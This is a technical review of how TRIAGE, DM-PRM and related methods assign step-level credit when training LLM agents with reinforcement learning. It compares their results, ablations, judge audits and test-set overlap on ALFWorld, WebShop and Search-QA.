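Regression is a broader category than its name suggests, because it includes harmless steps such as looking at the same object again. In the six ALFWorld and WebShop rollouts that the annotators labelled, regressions made up 48% of the ALFWorld steps and 43% of the WebShop steps, while no progress made up only 3% and 10%. In one of these rollouts, an agent that had to put a cool apple in the bin examined the same fridge fifteen times in a row. It completed the task on its 34th step, so GRPO would have given every look at the fridge the same positive credit as picking up the apple.

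Exploration has a separate label from no progress because an agent that doesn't know where the knife is has to look for it. A judge asked only whether a step advanced the task could easily treat the two alike, since both leave the task where it was. The expected reward $Q(s,a)$ of opening a drawer averages over everything the drawer might contain, given what the agent has seen so far. Opening a likely drawer can therefore have a positive advantage even in a rollout where the drawer turns out to be empty.

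*TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one step at a time from a successful ALFWorld rollout, replays the rest, and credits the removed step only if the task then fails. In its example, the agent explores two unrelated drawers before it finds the knife, and those four steps get no credit. That label is correct in hindsight, but the agent couldn't have known the knife was elsewhere. TRIAGE would instead give +0.5 to the first look into each drawer.

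### From a label to an advantage

For step $k$ of rollout $i$, with $c$ as the constant for the step's label, TRIAGE computes

$$A_{i,k}=A_i^{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,c_{i,k},\qquad \hat A_{i,k}=\frac{A_{i,k}-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}.$$

The mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$ cover all steps in the batch. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is 0.2 in ALFWorld and WebShop and 0.4 in Search-QA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine. In the earlier group with two successes out of eight, a weight of 0.2 gives these values before the normalisation:

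| Label | In a successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | +1.93 | −0.38 |
| Useful exploration | +1.83 | −0.48 |
| No progress | +1.71 | −0.60 |
| Regression | +1.63 | −0.68 |

The labels barely change the advantages. A step that checks the fridge for the fifteenth time still gets an advantage of +1.63 if the rollout succeeds. In any group of eight rollouts with both successes and failures, the smallest outcome advantage has magnitude 0.38, so at $\lambda=0.2$ no label can change the sign of a step's advantage.

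A correction this small can still matter because it always has the same sign. In the shopping example, the wrong click gets +1.73 when the agent recovers and −0.58 when it doesn't, for an average of about −0.12. A regression label adds −0.1 every time, which nearly doubles the average penalty on the click.

The normalisation can change signs, though. Failed rollouts are usually longer and contribute more steps, which pulls the batch mean below zero. If every group had two successes of 10 steps and six failures of 50, the mean would be about −0.4. Subtracting it would lift a decisive step in a failed rollout from −0.38 to just above zero, so training would slightly reinforce the step. The order of the steps stays the same, and a regression always ends up below the other steps of its rollout.

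When all eight rollouts fail, only the labels distinguish one step from another. The paper justifies the correction partly by treating the labels as a baseline, although they depend on the action. It also gives a formula for the error in the advantage, in which the error shrinks only if the judge is reliable enough.

### What the judge sees

The default judge is Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each step, it receives the task, the action and the resulting observation, along with up to five steps before and five after. It returns a label and a short piece of evidence, such as "repeat with no new information". The later steps help show whether exploration was useful. The judge doesn't receive the whole rollout or the final reward, so that its labels describe the step rather than copy the outcome.

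*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses DM-PRM, whose judge knows the outcome and returns a probability without any text.

In short rollouts, the judge can still see evidence of the outcome when the reward is withheld. A WebShop agent trained with TRIAGE takes about seven steps. In a seven-step rollout, the window around any of the middle five steps covers the entire rollout, so the judge can see which product the agent bought and compare it with the instruction.

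### Results

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 150 updates. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are means over ten independent training runs, with the standard deviation between runs. Search-QA was too expensive to repeat, so its figures come from one run each. These are the success rates for the larger model:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 2.3 | 43.3 |
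| GRPO, 300 updates | 83.7 ± 2.2 | 73.4 ± 2.6 | – |
| PPO | 81.7 ± 2.1 | 71.5 ± 2.0 | 45.3 |
| GRPO with a learned value head | 85.2 ± 2.7 | 70.8 ± 3.7 | 46.8 |
| GiGPO | 87.8 ± 2.2 | 74.3 ± 2.9 | – |
| TRIAGE | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 77.2 ± 2.2 | 48.1 |

With ten runs per method, the gains over GRPO in ALFWorld and WebShop are seven to eight times their standard error, so chance can't explain them. The smaller model gained even more in WebShop, where its success rate rose from 37.5% to 55.9%. In ALFWorld it rose from 45.2% to 56.4%, and in Search-QA from 39.4% to 42.3%.

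The judge makes each update take about 1.9 times as long. In the time TRIAGE took to do 150 updates, GRPO could have done between 255 and 285. With 300 updates, GRPO closed about half of the gap to TRIAGE but stayed 3.8 points behind in both environments. The paper describes GRPO as nearly saturated after 150 updates, but its further gain of three to four points suggests it was still learning. TRIAGE ran for only 150 updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead would remain if both methods trained for longer.

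GiGPO matches TRIAGE on ALFWorld without a judge, but TRIAGE leads by 2.9 points on WebShop, about two and a half standard errors. The case for using a judge is strongest in search tasks, where GiGPO has little to compare. TRIAGE mentions combining labels with outcome comparisons only as future work.

The value head tests whether any step-level signal would have done as well. It is a single linear layer on top of the policy network, trained to predict the discounted outcome after each step. The credit for a step is the change in this prediction, much like progress in AgentPRM, and it is mixed in with the same weight as in TRIAGE. The value head raised success by 5.6 points in ALFWorld and 3.5 in Search-QA, but by only 0.7 in WebShop.

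According to the paper, the value head fails in WebShop because the typical regression there is a click on an option the agent has already selected. The page hardly changes, so the value head's prediction can't distinguish the useful first click from the repeat. TRIAGE's judge reads the history and labels the repeat a regression.

But even a perfect value estimate would give a harmless repeated click a credit of about zero, since the click doesn't affect the purchase. TRIAGE penalises it anyway, which amounts to a preference for short rollouts. Agents trained with TRIAGE do finish sooner than those trained with GRPO. In ALFWorld, completed rollouts averaged 21.9 steps with TRIAGE and 24.5 with GRPO. In WebShop, they averaged 6.8 and 8.0.

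### Labels against scores

TRIAGE tested whether the labels themselves matter by replacing the constant in the formula with a progress score between −1 and 1 from the same judge. The rest of training stayed the same.

| Step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 79.6 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Score from −1 to 1 | 84.8 ± 2.8 | 72.1 ± 2.8 | 45.9 |
| Four labels | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 77.2 ± 2.2 | 48.1 |

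In WebShop, the progress scores produced less than a third of the gain that the labels did, so the same model's coarse labels worked better than its finer scores. The definitions that come with the labels may explain this more than coarseness does. Under those definitions, a repeated click is worse than no progress and a first look has some value. A judge asked for a progress score has to decide both questions itself. Scores produced with equally detailed instructions would be a fairer comparison.

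An earlier system shows what such instructions can look like. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*, rewarded search agents for individual turns and used a language model as one source of the rewards. The revised version, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2026), uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Unlike TRIAGE's judge, this one sees the correct answer. It scores each search turn from −1 to 1 by adding up three parts:

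- +0.1 if the output has the right format, −0.2 if it doesn't
- +0.3 if the retrieved text helps towards the correct answer
- −0.1 for every search so far, including the current one

A helpful first search in the right format gets +0.3, and a useless one gets 0. By the third search, these scores fall to +0.1 and −0.2. The rubric allows only three different scores at any turn, so this judge is about as coarse as TRIAGE's, even though its scale looks continuous. A helpful search in the wrong format gets the same score as a useless search in the right one.

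Wei and colleagues add their step scores to the reward in PPO, with no discount and with $\lambda=1$ in generalized advantage estimation, so a high score for the third search also raises the credit of the first two. In TRIAGE, by contrast, a label affects only its own step, except through the normalisation.

Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the agent trained with turn scores gave the exact answer 44.7% of the time, against 43.2% for PPO with outcome rewards alone and 42.9% for PPO with intermediate rewards merged into the final one. The comparison is loose because the outcome-only agent was a public checkpoint and the merged-reward figures came from an earlier paper that rewarded other things. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, which was correct in 99.9% of cases with turn scores and 89.5% with outcome rewards alone.

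A test on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is more informative about where to put step rewards, although it involved no judge. An agent trained with PPO solved 38.3% of the puzzles with the outcome reward alone. Adding intermediate rewards raised this to 50.8% when the agent received them all at the end, and to 65.6% when it received each one at the turn it applied to.

In the search task, Wei and colleagues also tried splitting each rollout into separate training examples, one per turn. An agent trained this way with turn scores earned high intermediate rewards but answered only 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when trained the same way on outcomes alone. This suggests that turn scores still need to be linked to the final result.

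### The same judge without reasoning

TRIAGE can also do harm. When the judge had to answer without reasoning first, both policies ended up below GRPO in ALFWorld and WebShop. The smaller one scored as follows:

| Step credit, Qwen3-1.7B | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 45.2 ± 2.5 | 37.5 ± 2.8 | 39.4 |
| Judge without reasoning | 40.7 ± 2.1 | 35.1 ± 2.2 | 40.2 |
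| Judge with reasoning but no evidence | 51.8 ± 1.8 | 49.6 ± 1.9 | 41.1 |
| Judge with reasoning and evidence | 56.4 ± 1.2 | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 42.3 |

The model, the labels and the constants were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the quality of the verdicts. Asking for evidence with each label also helped.

An audit of the judge suggests what went wrong. Two annotators independently labelled 135 steps from 18 rollouts, three each from ALFWorld and WebShop and twelve from Search-QA. They agreed on 88.1% of the steps, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The table compares the judge's labels with the human ones using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of steps given a label that deserve it) and recall (the share of steps deserving a label that get it).

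| Label and outcome | Steps | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression in a success | 35 | 29.2 | 86.1 |
| Regression in a failure | 20 | 81.1 | 91.9 |
| Exploration in a success | 29 | 56.1 | 78.7 |
| Exploration in a failure | 21 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| Decisive progress in a success | 25 | 55.6 | 65.1 |

Without reasoning, the judge recognises regressions in failed rollouts but misses most of them in successful ones, which is where GRPO needs correcting. A larger judge doesn't solve the problem. Without reasoning, a judge with 14 billion parameters scored 5.7 on regressions in successful rollouts, and one with 32 billion scored 35.9. Reasoning raised these scores to 72.7 and 88.6.

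Merely overlooking regressions shouldn't push TRIAGE below GRPO, since the larger policy still did slightly better than GRPO with the regression penalty set to zero. More likely, the judge labels repeats as exploration or progress. A useless click in a successful rollout then gains 0.1 or 0.2 on top of the outcome advantage when it should lose 0.1. The judge also got worse at every other label, so mislabelled regressions in successful rollouts may not explain the whole drop in performance.

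### How much the audit can bear

The audit covers only 135 steps, and all 35 regressions in successful rollouts come from just three rollouts. Fifteen of those regressions are the looks at the fridge. The score of 86.1 therefore measures recognition of a few loops more than recognition of regressions in general.

The paper prints the label for each step, so readers can see where the reasoning judge goes wrong. The judge found 31 of the 35 regressions and wrongly flagged six other steps in successful rollouts. Two of those six were the purchases that completed the two successful WebShop tasks. In ALFWorld, the judge did not label as decisive any of the five steps in which the agent carried the right object to the right place. It also mislabelled all five no-progress steps.

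Agreement with the annotators varied widely between environments, at 47 of 62 steps in ALFWorld, 17 of 30 in WebShop and 42 of 43 in Search-QA. The low figure for WebShop is surprising, given that TRIAGE raised success there by 7.1 points. But many of the errors were mix-ups between two labels whose constants have the same sign, such as decisive progress and exploration, so the credit had the right sign for 25 of the 30 WebShop steps. The fixed constants make the method more tolerant of errors than the agreement rate implies.

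The near-perfect figure for Search-QA is somewhat suspect. The judge labelled all eight wrong final answers as regressions and all four right ones as decisive. But one of the eight was Wilhelm Röntgen, given for a question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Röntgen did win that prize, so the automatic checker probably rejected the answer over its exact wording. A judge without access to the outcome should have accepted it, so the last observation may have revealed the result.

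The failed rollouts in the audit contain no decisive steps, and none of them come from ALFWorld. The audit therefore can't show how the judge treats an agent that heats the right object and then puts it in the wrong place. This is the clearest case of a useful step in a failed rollout, and the paper describes this as the main gap for a larger audit to fill.

Agreement with human judgements also doesn't prove that a step affected the outcome. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted software-repair agents from points along failed rollouts. For 66% of the mistakes that judges had marked, the chance of success didn't drop at the marked step.

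### Which labels matter

Setting individual constants to zero shows how much each label contributes to the larger model's results. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the standard deviations across runs were again about two to three points.

| Variant | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRIAGE | 87.5 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| No bonus for exploration | 85.8 | 75.5 | 47.5 |
| No penalty for regression | 81.4 | 73.1 | 46.7 |
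| GRPO | 79.6 | 70.1 | 43.3 |

The regression penalty accounts for 6.1 of the 7.9 points gained in ALFWorld and 4.1 of the 7.1 in WebShop. In Search-QA, by contrast, most of the gain remains without the penalty. However, each of these figures comes from one run.

Without its bonus, exploration gets almost the same credit as no progress, and performance drops by 1.7 points in both ALFWorld and WebShop, or about one and a half standard errors each. The distinction between exploration and no progress is the main idea behind the labels, but the evidence that it improves training is fairly weak. TRIAGE seems to work mostly by discouraging repetition.

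The strength of the correction matters less than its presence, at least within the range tested in WebShop:

| Mixing weight | Regression constant −0.25 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 74.1 |
| 0.2 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| 0.4 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 71.8 |

All nine settings beat GRPO's 70.1%. The standard error of each figure is a little under one point, so the ranking of neighbouring settings is unreliable. The drop in the bottom right corner is clearer, and we would expect it if the judge sometimes flags good steps, because a stronger penalty makes each false alarm more harmful. Doubling the penalty also lowered success in ALFWorld, from 87.5% to 85.1%. These sweeps were run on the test tasks after the settings had been fixed, so they didn't influence the choice.

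The annotators described all 35 regressions in successful rollouts as repeats of some kind. If most of the benefit comes from discouraging repeats, a judge call for every step may be unnecessary. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge during training. Before training, a language model writes a checklist for each type of task, covering evidence the agent may uncover, parts of the task it must carry out, and invalid actions. During training, the result of each step is checked against the list. Most of the reward is for items that a step satisfies for the first time in the rollout, so a second look at the fridge earns little, but it isn't penalized as it would be in TRIAGE.

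With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TRCA reached 92.0% in ALFWorld and 78.4% in WebShop, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% for GRPO. TRCA also compares steps taken in similar states, as GiGPO does, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the checklist. GraphGPO, which builds a graph of states and derives step credit from successful outcomes, came close without a checklist, at 91.7% in ALFWorld and 75.5% in WebShop.

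## One yes-or-no question for each step: DM-PRM

The judge in DM-PRM answers one yes-or-no question about each step with a probability, and training adds a rescaled version of that probability to the advantage. The judge produces no text, so it can't write out any reasoning before it answers. In TRIAGE, the agent did worse than with plain GRPO when the judge had to answer without reasoning first. But *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate by 23.7 points in ALFWorld and 13.1 in WebShop. The December version of the paper is titled *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*.

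### The judge and its question

The judge is Jev 1.13, a decision model from TypeSafe. Decision models read text but can only choose among answers the user defines in advance, and they give a probability for each. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) lists a price of about four cents per million input tokens and a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Fan and colleagues use Jev without fine-tuning or step labels. They don't know its training data, which may include ALFWorld or WebShop.

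For each rollout, the judge receives the task, the first observation, and a log of every action and the environment's response, with the outcome on the last line. One request can hold up to 24 questions, so a 50-step rollout takes three requests.

The question is whether the step made progress towards completing the task, and its wording defines progress. In ALFWorld, the answer should be yes if the agent goes to or opens an unsearched place that could hold a needed object, picks up such an object, brings it where it belongs or uses the right appliance on it. It should be no if the step has no effect or repeats an earlier one, or if the agent returns to a searched place without a reason or handles an object not needed for the task. A yes therefore covers both decisive progress and useful exploration, which TRIAGE labels separately.

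The probabilities still distinguish the two to some extent. Before any training, Fan and colleagues scored 5,814 steps from rollouts that mixed expert and random actions. Taking an object named in the task scored 0.92 on average, and taking any other object scored 0.07. A first visit to a place scored 0.44, a return visit 0.17, and looking around or examining things 0.10.

### From a probability to a credit

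Let $p_{i,k}$ be the judge's probability for step $k$ of rollout $i$. The new advantage is

$$A_{i,k}=A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k}+w\,c_{i,k},\qquad c_{i,k}=\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu_x}{\max(\sigma_x,\,0.1)} .$$

$A^{\text{RL}}$ is the advantage from GRPO or another method, after that method's own normalisation. DM-PRM pools the step scores from all eight rollouts of task $x$, and $\mu_x$ is their average and $\sigma_x$ their standard deviation. The mixing weight $w$ is 1 in ALFWorld.

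The floor of 0.1 matters when all steps score about the same. If half the steps in a group score 0.05 and the other half 0.07, the standard deviation is 0.01. The floor reduces the credits for this trivial difference from ±1 to ±0.1.

The average score in the first ALFWorld iteration was 0.15. The table uses that iteration's average scores for three kinds of step and assumes a standard deviation of 0.2. The last two columns give the new advantages in the earlier group with two successes out of eight.

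| Step | Score | Credit | In a successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a new place | 0.48 | +1.65 | +3.38 | +1.07 |
| Return to a place | 0.14 | −0.05 | +1.68 | −0.63 |
| No effect or invalid | 0.06 | −0.45 | +1.28 | −1.03 |

This is a much stronger intervention than TRIAGE's. A typical visit to a new place gets a positive advantage even in a failed rollout, so the agent learns to explore whether or not it succeeds. Each score affects only its own step, so going to the fridge gets no extra credit if the agent later finds the apple there. Fan and colleagues call the credit an auxiliary objective and acknowledge that it can change the policy that training converges to.

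TypeSafe advertises Jev's probabilities as calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Outside tests disagree about whether they are. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found 79.5% accuracy at an average confidence of 88.1%. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that no fixed model can be calibrated for every user's data, and recommends treating the outputs as scores. DM-PRM largely does this, since its credits would stay the same if every score in a group were 0.1 too high or were scaled by the same factor, as long as the standard deviation remained above the floor.

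### When every rollout fails

In the first training iteration, all eight rollouts failed in 9 of the 16 task groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal about the task, though the agent still learns to write valid actions because the training code subtracts 0.1 for each invalid one. DM-PRM assigns credit in every group because it uses the step scores rather than differences between outcomes.

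The nine failed ALFWorld groups contained 3,600 steps. Going somewhere new, opening something or handling an object made up 21% of these steps, but 93% of the top tenth by credit. In 70 of the 72 rollouts, the highest-scored step was an action that had an effect. The judge can evidently distinguish searching from idling. These figures only sort steps by type, so it is harder to know whether the judge can also distinguish a promising search from a hopeless one.

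DM-PRM's early lead in training fits this explanation. DM-PRM with GRPO reached 80% success on ALFWorld's validation tasks after 70 iterations, whereas GiGPO needed 120 and GRPO alone didn't reach 80% in 150.

### How the shopping agent learned not to buy

The same formula failed in WebShop. In a pilot run, the number of episodes that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three iterations. The average scores by kind of action, taken before any update, explain why:

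| WebShop (mean 0.20) | Score | ALFWorld (mean 0.15) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to search | 0.47 | Switch on a lamp | 0.45 |
| Search | 0.46 | Open something | 0.40 |
| Open a product | 0.25 | Pick up an object | 0.37 |
| Turn a page | 0.24 | Put down an object | 0.37 |
| Select an option | 0.18 | Heat, cool or clean | 0.35 |
| Open a sub-page | 0.13 | Go to a place | 0.26 |
| Buy | 0.08 | Close something | 0.12 |
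| No effect | 0.06 | Look or examine | 0.09 |
| | | No effect | 0.06 |

Before training, the agent succeeds in about 4% of WebShop episodes, so nearly all its purchases are wrong and the judge correctly scores them low. But the resulting credit penalises buying in general and rewards going back to search, even though the agent must buy something to succeed.

Subtracting the group mean doesn't cause this problem, and subtracting a different constant wouldn't fix it. As the first section explained, a baseline that doesn't depend on the action drops out of the expected gradient. On a product page, for example, the agent can buy (0.08) or go back to search (0.47), and subtracting the same constant from both numbers doesn't change the gap between them.

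DM-PRM's remedy is to compare each step only with steps of its own kind:

$$c_{i,k}=\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu_{x,\kappa}}{\max(\sigma_x,\,0.1)} .$$

Here $\kappa$ is the kind of step, defined by the types of page and action, and $\mu_{x,\kappa}$ is the average score of steps of that kind in the group. There are eleven kinds, including searching, opening a product from the results, selecting an option and buying. Suppose four rollouts in a group end in purchases with scores of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.14, and all scores pooled together have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With the pooled mean, the purchases' credits are −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 and −0.3. With the purchases' own mean of 0.08, they are −0.2, −0.1, 0 and +0.3.

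The credits of each kind now sum to zero within a group, so training no longer pushes the agent away from buying in general. However, the least bad purchase gets a positive credit even if it was wrong.

Fan and colleagues describe the choice between kinds of action as left to the outcome reward. That is true on average but not on each page. Treat the policy $\pi$ as choosing a kind $\kappa$ in state $s$, then an action $a$ of that kind. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the credit's expected contribution to the gradient is

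$$\sum_\kappa\big(\bar p_\kappa(s)-\mu_{x,\kappa}\big)\nabla\pi(\kappa\mid s)+\sum_\kappa\pi(\kappa\mid s)\sum_{a\in\kappa}p(s,a)\,\nabla\pi(a\mid\kappa,s),$$

where $p(s,a)$ is the action's score and $\bar p_\kappa(s)$ is the average score of that kind of action in $s$. The second sum ranks actions within a kind, and the baseline has no effect on it. The first sum changes how often the agent chooses each kind. It depends on whether buying here would score better than the group's usual purchase, relative to the same comparison for going back. The agent can therefore still learn from the credit to buy on the right product's page and to leave the wrong one.

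DM-PRM assigns each click that does nothing to the most frequent kind on its page. On a product page, for example, such a click is compared with real option clicks and usually receives less credit. If these clicks formed their own kind, their average credit would be zero and the agent would have little reason to stop making them.

To choose between the two baselines, Fan and colleagues check the average scores from the first iteration. If the kinds of action that complete a task score above the overall mean, as they do in ALFWorld, the pooled baseline pushes the agent in a useful direction. If they score below it, each kind needs its own baseline. The check takes almost no extra work and would have revealed the WebShop failure. But the pilot runs had already exposed that failure, so the check hasn't yet been shown to predict the right baseline for a new environment.

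In the WebShop pilots with a weight of $w=1$, the credit dominated the update even with the new baseline, and the agent learned to buy late, so all the main WebShop runs use $w=0.3$.

### Results with the 1.5-billion-parameter model

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 150 iterations and tested every final model on the same episodes. ALFWorld has one set of tasks in rooms seen in training and another in new rooms. The table gives success rates with the standard deviation across training runs. There were usually three runs, but GRPO had two in WebShop and GraphGPO had one in ALFWorld.

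| Method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 ± 3.6 | 63.7 ± 8.6 | 59.1 ± 1.0 |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0 ± 3.4 | 92.9 ± 1.4 | 72.2 ± 0.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 ± 3.1 | 86.6 ± 1.1 | 66.1 ± 7.6 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3 ± 3.1 | 93.5 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 4.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 88.3 | 73.8 ± 3.3 |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0 ± 1.3 | 93.6 ± 4.0 | 75.9 ± 2.2 |

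The gains over GRPO are far larger than the variation between runs. In ALFWorld, the 95% intervals for the gain are 17 to 30 points in seen rooms and 23 to 35 points in unseen ones, although they come from resampling the test games rather than the training runs. The largest improvement was on tasks that require examining an object under a lamp, where success in seen rooms rose from 38.2% to 91.2%.

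DM-PRM adds less to methods that already have step credit. In ALFWorld, it added about five to seven points to GiGPO and GraphGPO. In WebShop, the gains of 3.5 and 2.1 points are smaller than the spread between runs. The GiGPO baseline in WebShop may be slightly weak, because it divides the step credit by its standard deviation. The released code doesn't do this for WebShop by default, and Feng and colleagues got better WebShop results without the division.

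Adding DM-PRM lowered success on some types of task in seen rooms. With GiGPO, success fell from 81.1% to 67.8% on two-object tasks and from 94.7% to 92.7% on heating tasks. With GraphGPO, it fell by 3.9 points on two-object tasks and by 2.7 points each on cleaning and heating tasks. Most of these drops are small enough to be noise, and even the largest is uncertain, because the runs with DM-PRM had a standard deviation of 12.7 points. A plausible reason for the largest drop is that an agent delivering two objects must return to a place it has already visited, and the judge tends to score returns low. The problem isn't consistent, though, since GRPO with DM-PRM did better than GiGPO on two-object tasks in unseen rooms.

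Adding DM-PRM's credit to GRPO made the trained agent explore more in ALFWorld. The share of steps that went back to a place it had already visited fell from 43% to 24%, and the share that went to a new place rose from 14% to 38%. GiGPO's agent was still quicker on easy episodes. In seen rooms, it solved 62.9% of episodes within ten steps, compared with 53.4% for GRPO with DM-PRM, which did better only when the agents had 30 steps or more. GiGPO's discount directly rewards short routes, while DM-PRM's credit rewards further searching, such as looking in another cabinet.

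In WebShop, the agent trained with GRPO bought the wrong product in 25.7% of test episodes, and DM-PRM cut this to 12.5%. The share of episodes without a purchase rose from 4.7% to 7.2%, so the agent may still have had a slight tendency to avoid buying. The gain over GiGPO came from a drop in episodes without a purchase, from 5.5% to 0.9%, while the share with a wrong product stayed at about 19%.

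### What the judge costs

Scoring the 128 rollouts of an ALFWorld iteration takes about ten seconds and costs about 12 cents. Scoring a whole run costs just under 20 dollars and takes less than 2% of the run's time. The agent learns to finish sooner, so the runs with DM-PRM generated over a third fewer steps than those with GRPO. On one of the three sets of training games, training took 59.9 hours with DM-PRM and 69.9 with GRPO. TRIAGE's reasoning judge, by contrast, nearly doubled the time per update.

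Fan and colleagues also compared Jev's cost with that of a large language model, Claude Sonnet 5, on four benchmarks for finding errors. For every thousand tasks, the language model cost 11 to 27 dollars and Jev cost 6 to 73 cents. They compared speed too, but not accuracy, and they didn't use the language model as the judge in any training run, so the comparison doesn't show whether Jev's verdicts are as good.

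### A simple rule in place of the judge

A skeptic might suspect that any penalty for wasted steps would have worked as well. To test this, Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or exactly repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The formula and the weight stayed the same. These are the success rates in ALFWorld after 60 iterations:

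| Step credit | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 26.4 |
| Rule | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| DM-PRM | 72.1 | 82.9 |
| DM-PRM, weight 0.3 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| DM-PRM, reworded question | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| None (GiGPO) | 44.3 | 36.7 |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 80.7 | 87.1 |

The agent trained with the rule ended up close to the untrained model's success rates of 7.6% in seen rooms and 4.8% in unseen ones. It quickly stopped making moves that had no effect, even faster than the agent trained with the judge. But it looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more and more often. The rule scored these actions 1 because they return some text, although they did nothing for the task. The judge scored them around 0.1, and in the agent trained with it they fell from 23% of steps to 3%.

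Each row is a single training run, so the smaller differences mean little, but the collapse under the rule is too large to dismiss as noise. It shows that bad step credit can undo the benefit of a correct outcome reward, which all of these runs had.

This control doesn't show that step credit needs a judge, because its rule leaves out most of what the ALFWorld question specifies. A programmer could also give 0 for looking around and for returning to a searched place, and 1 for taking an object named in the task. A rule with the same content as the question would have been a stronger baseline. TRCA's checklist, which needs no judge during training, improved considerably on its own GRPO baseline in ALFWorld. WebShop is probably a better place to look for the judge's advantage, since it is hard to write a rule for whether a product plausibly matches an instruction, but Fan and colleagues ran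 this control only in ALFWorld.

### A judge that knows the outcome

Since the log ends with the result, the judge could score every step of a successful rollout high and every step of a failed one low. The credit would then only repeat the outcome advantage.

Fan and colleagues answer this by analysing the first 25 iterations of one ALFWorld run. The kind of step explained 39% of the variance in the scores, and the outcome explained 7%. Almost all of the variance in the credit was within rollouts. Actions that had no effect got the same low score in successful and failed rollouts.

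The variance figures are good evidence against the objection for ALFWorld. The comparison of actions without effect is an easy test, because the environment returns "Nothing happens" for them. A pointless step in a successful rollout is harder to recognise when it returns other text, and TRIAGE's judge without reasoning failed on such steps. The DM-PRM paper reports that a failed rollout almost never had a higher average score than the median success, as evidence that the agent wasn't learning to get high scores from the judge without doing the task, but scores that only reflected the outcome would produce the same pattern.

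There is no such analysis for WebShop, where the outcome probably has much more influence. The WebShop question includes an instruction to use the result. The judge should treat the product and the selected options as right if the purchase matched, and otherwise work out which step went wrong. In one pair of rollouts for the same task, opening the product and buying it both scored above 0.9 in the successful rollout and below 0.1 in the failed one.

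Using the outcome in this way is legitimate, since it is already available during training, and it may well make the verdicts more accurate. But part of the credit for the purchase then counts the outcome a second time. When a click does nothing, WebShop returns the same page with no message, so the researchers' code adds a note to the log to help the judge see that nothing happened. Moving to a new environment can therefore take more than writing a question.

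### Test goals that also occur in training

The standard WebShop code is supposed to reserve 500 goals for testing, but each environment shuffles the goals with its own random seed, so the reserved positions hold different goals in different environments. As a result, 91% of the test goals also occur in training. Fan and colleagues report this overlap and believe it also affects the published results of other methods that use the code. The overlap doesn't obviously favour DM-PRM over GRPO, but the 72.2% success rate may partly reflect goals seen in training.

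They therefore retrained both methods and tested them on 500 goals that never occur in training. GRPO reached 69.2% and DM-PRM 77.0%, a gain of 7.8 points instead of 13.1, with one run per method. DM-PRM was about twenty points ahead after both 25 and 50 iterations, so much of its advantage on this split was that it learned faster. The new test goals still share products with the training goals. The pilot runs used to choose the WebShop baseline and weight also used held-out goals, which may have favoured DM-PRM slightly.

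In a third comparison, which used GraphGPO's code and the standard goals, GRPO scored 65.8% in one run and DM-PRM averaged 74.9% over three. DM-PRM's advantage in WebShop ranges from about 8 to 13 points, depending on the set-up.

### Has credit assignment been addressed?

There is strong evidence that a cheap general-purpose judge can supply useful step credit for a small agent in ALFWorld. The paper's title goes well beyond this evidence, because Fan and colleagues never measure how a step changed the chance of success. They show that agents trained on the scores succeed more often, but this could happen even if the scores mostly encourage good habits such as searching new places.

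Jung and colleagues did take such measurements for PROVER. In their test of CriticSearch, its yes-or-no verdicts improved little on GRPO, which is also a reason for caution. DM-PRM differs from CriticSearch in the judge, the wording of the question, the normalisation and the weight, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

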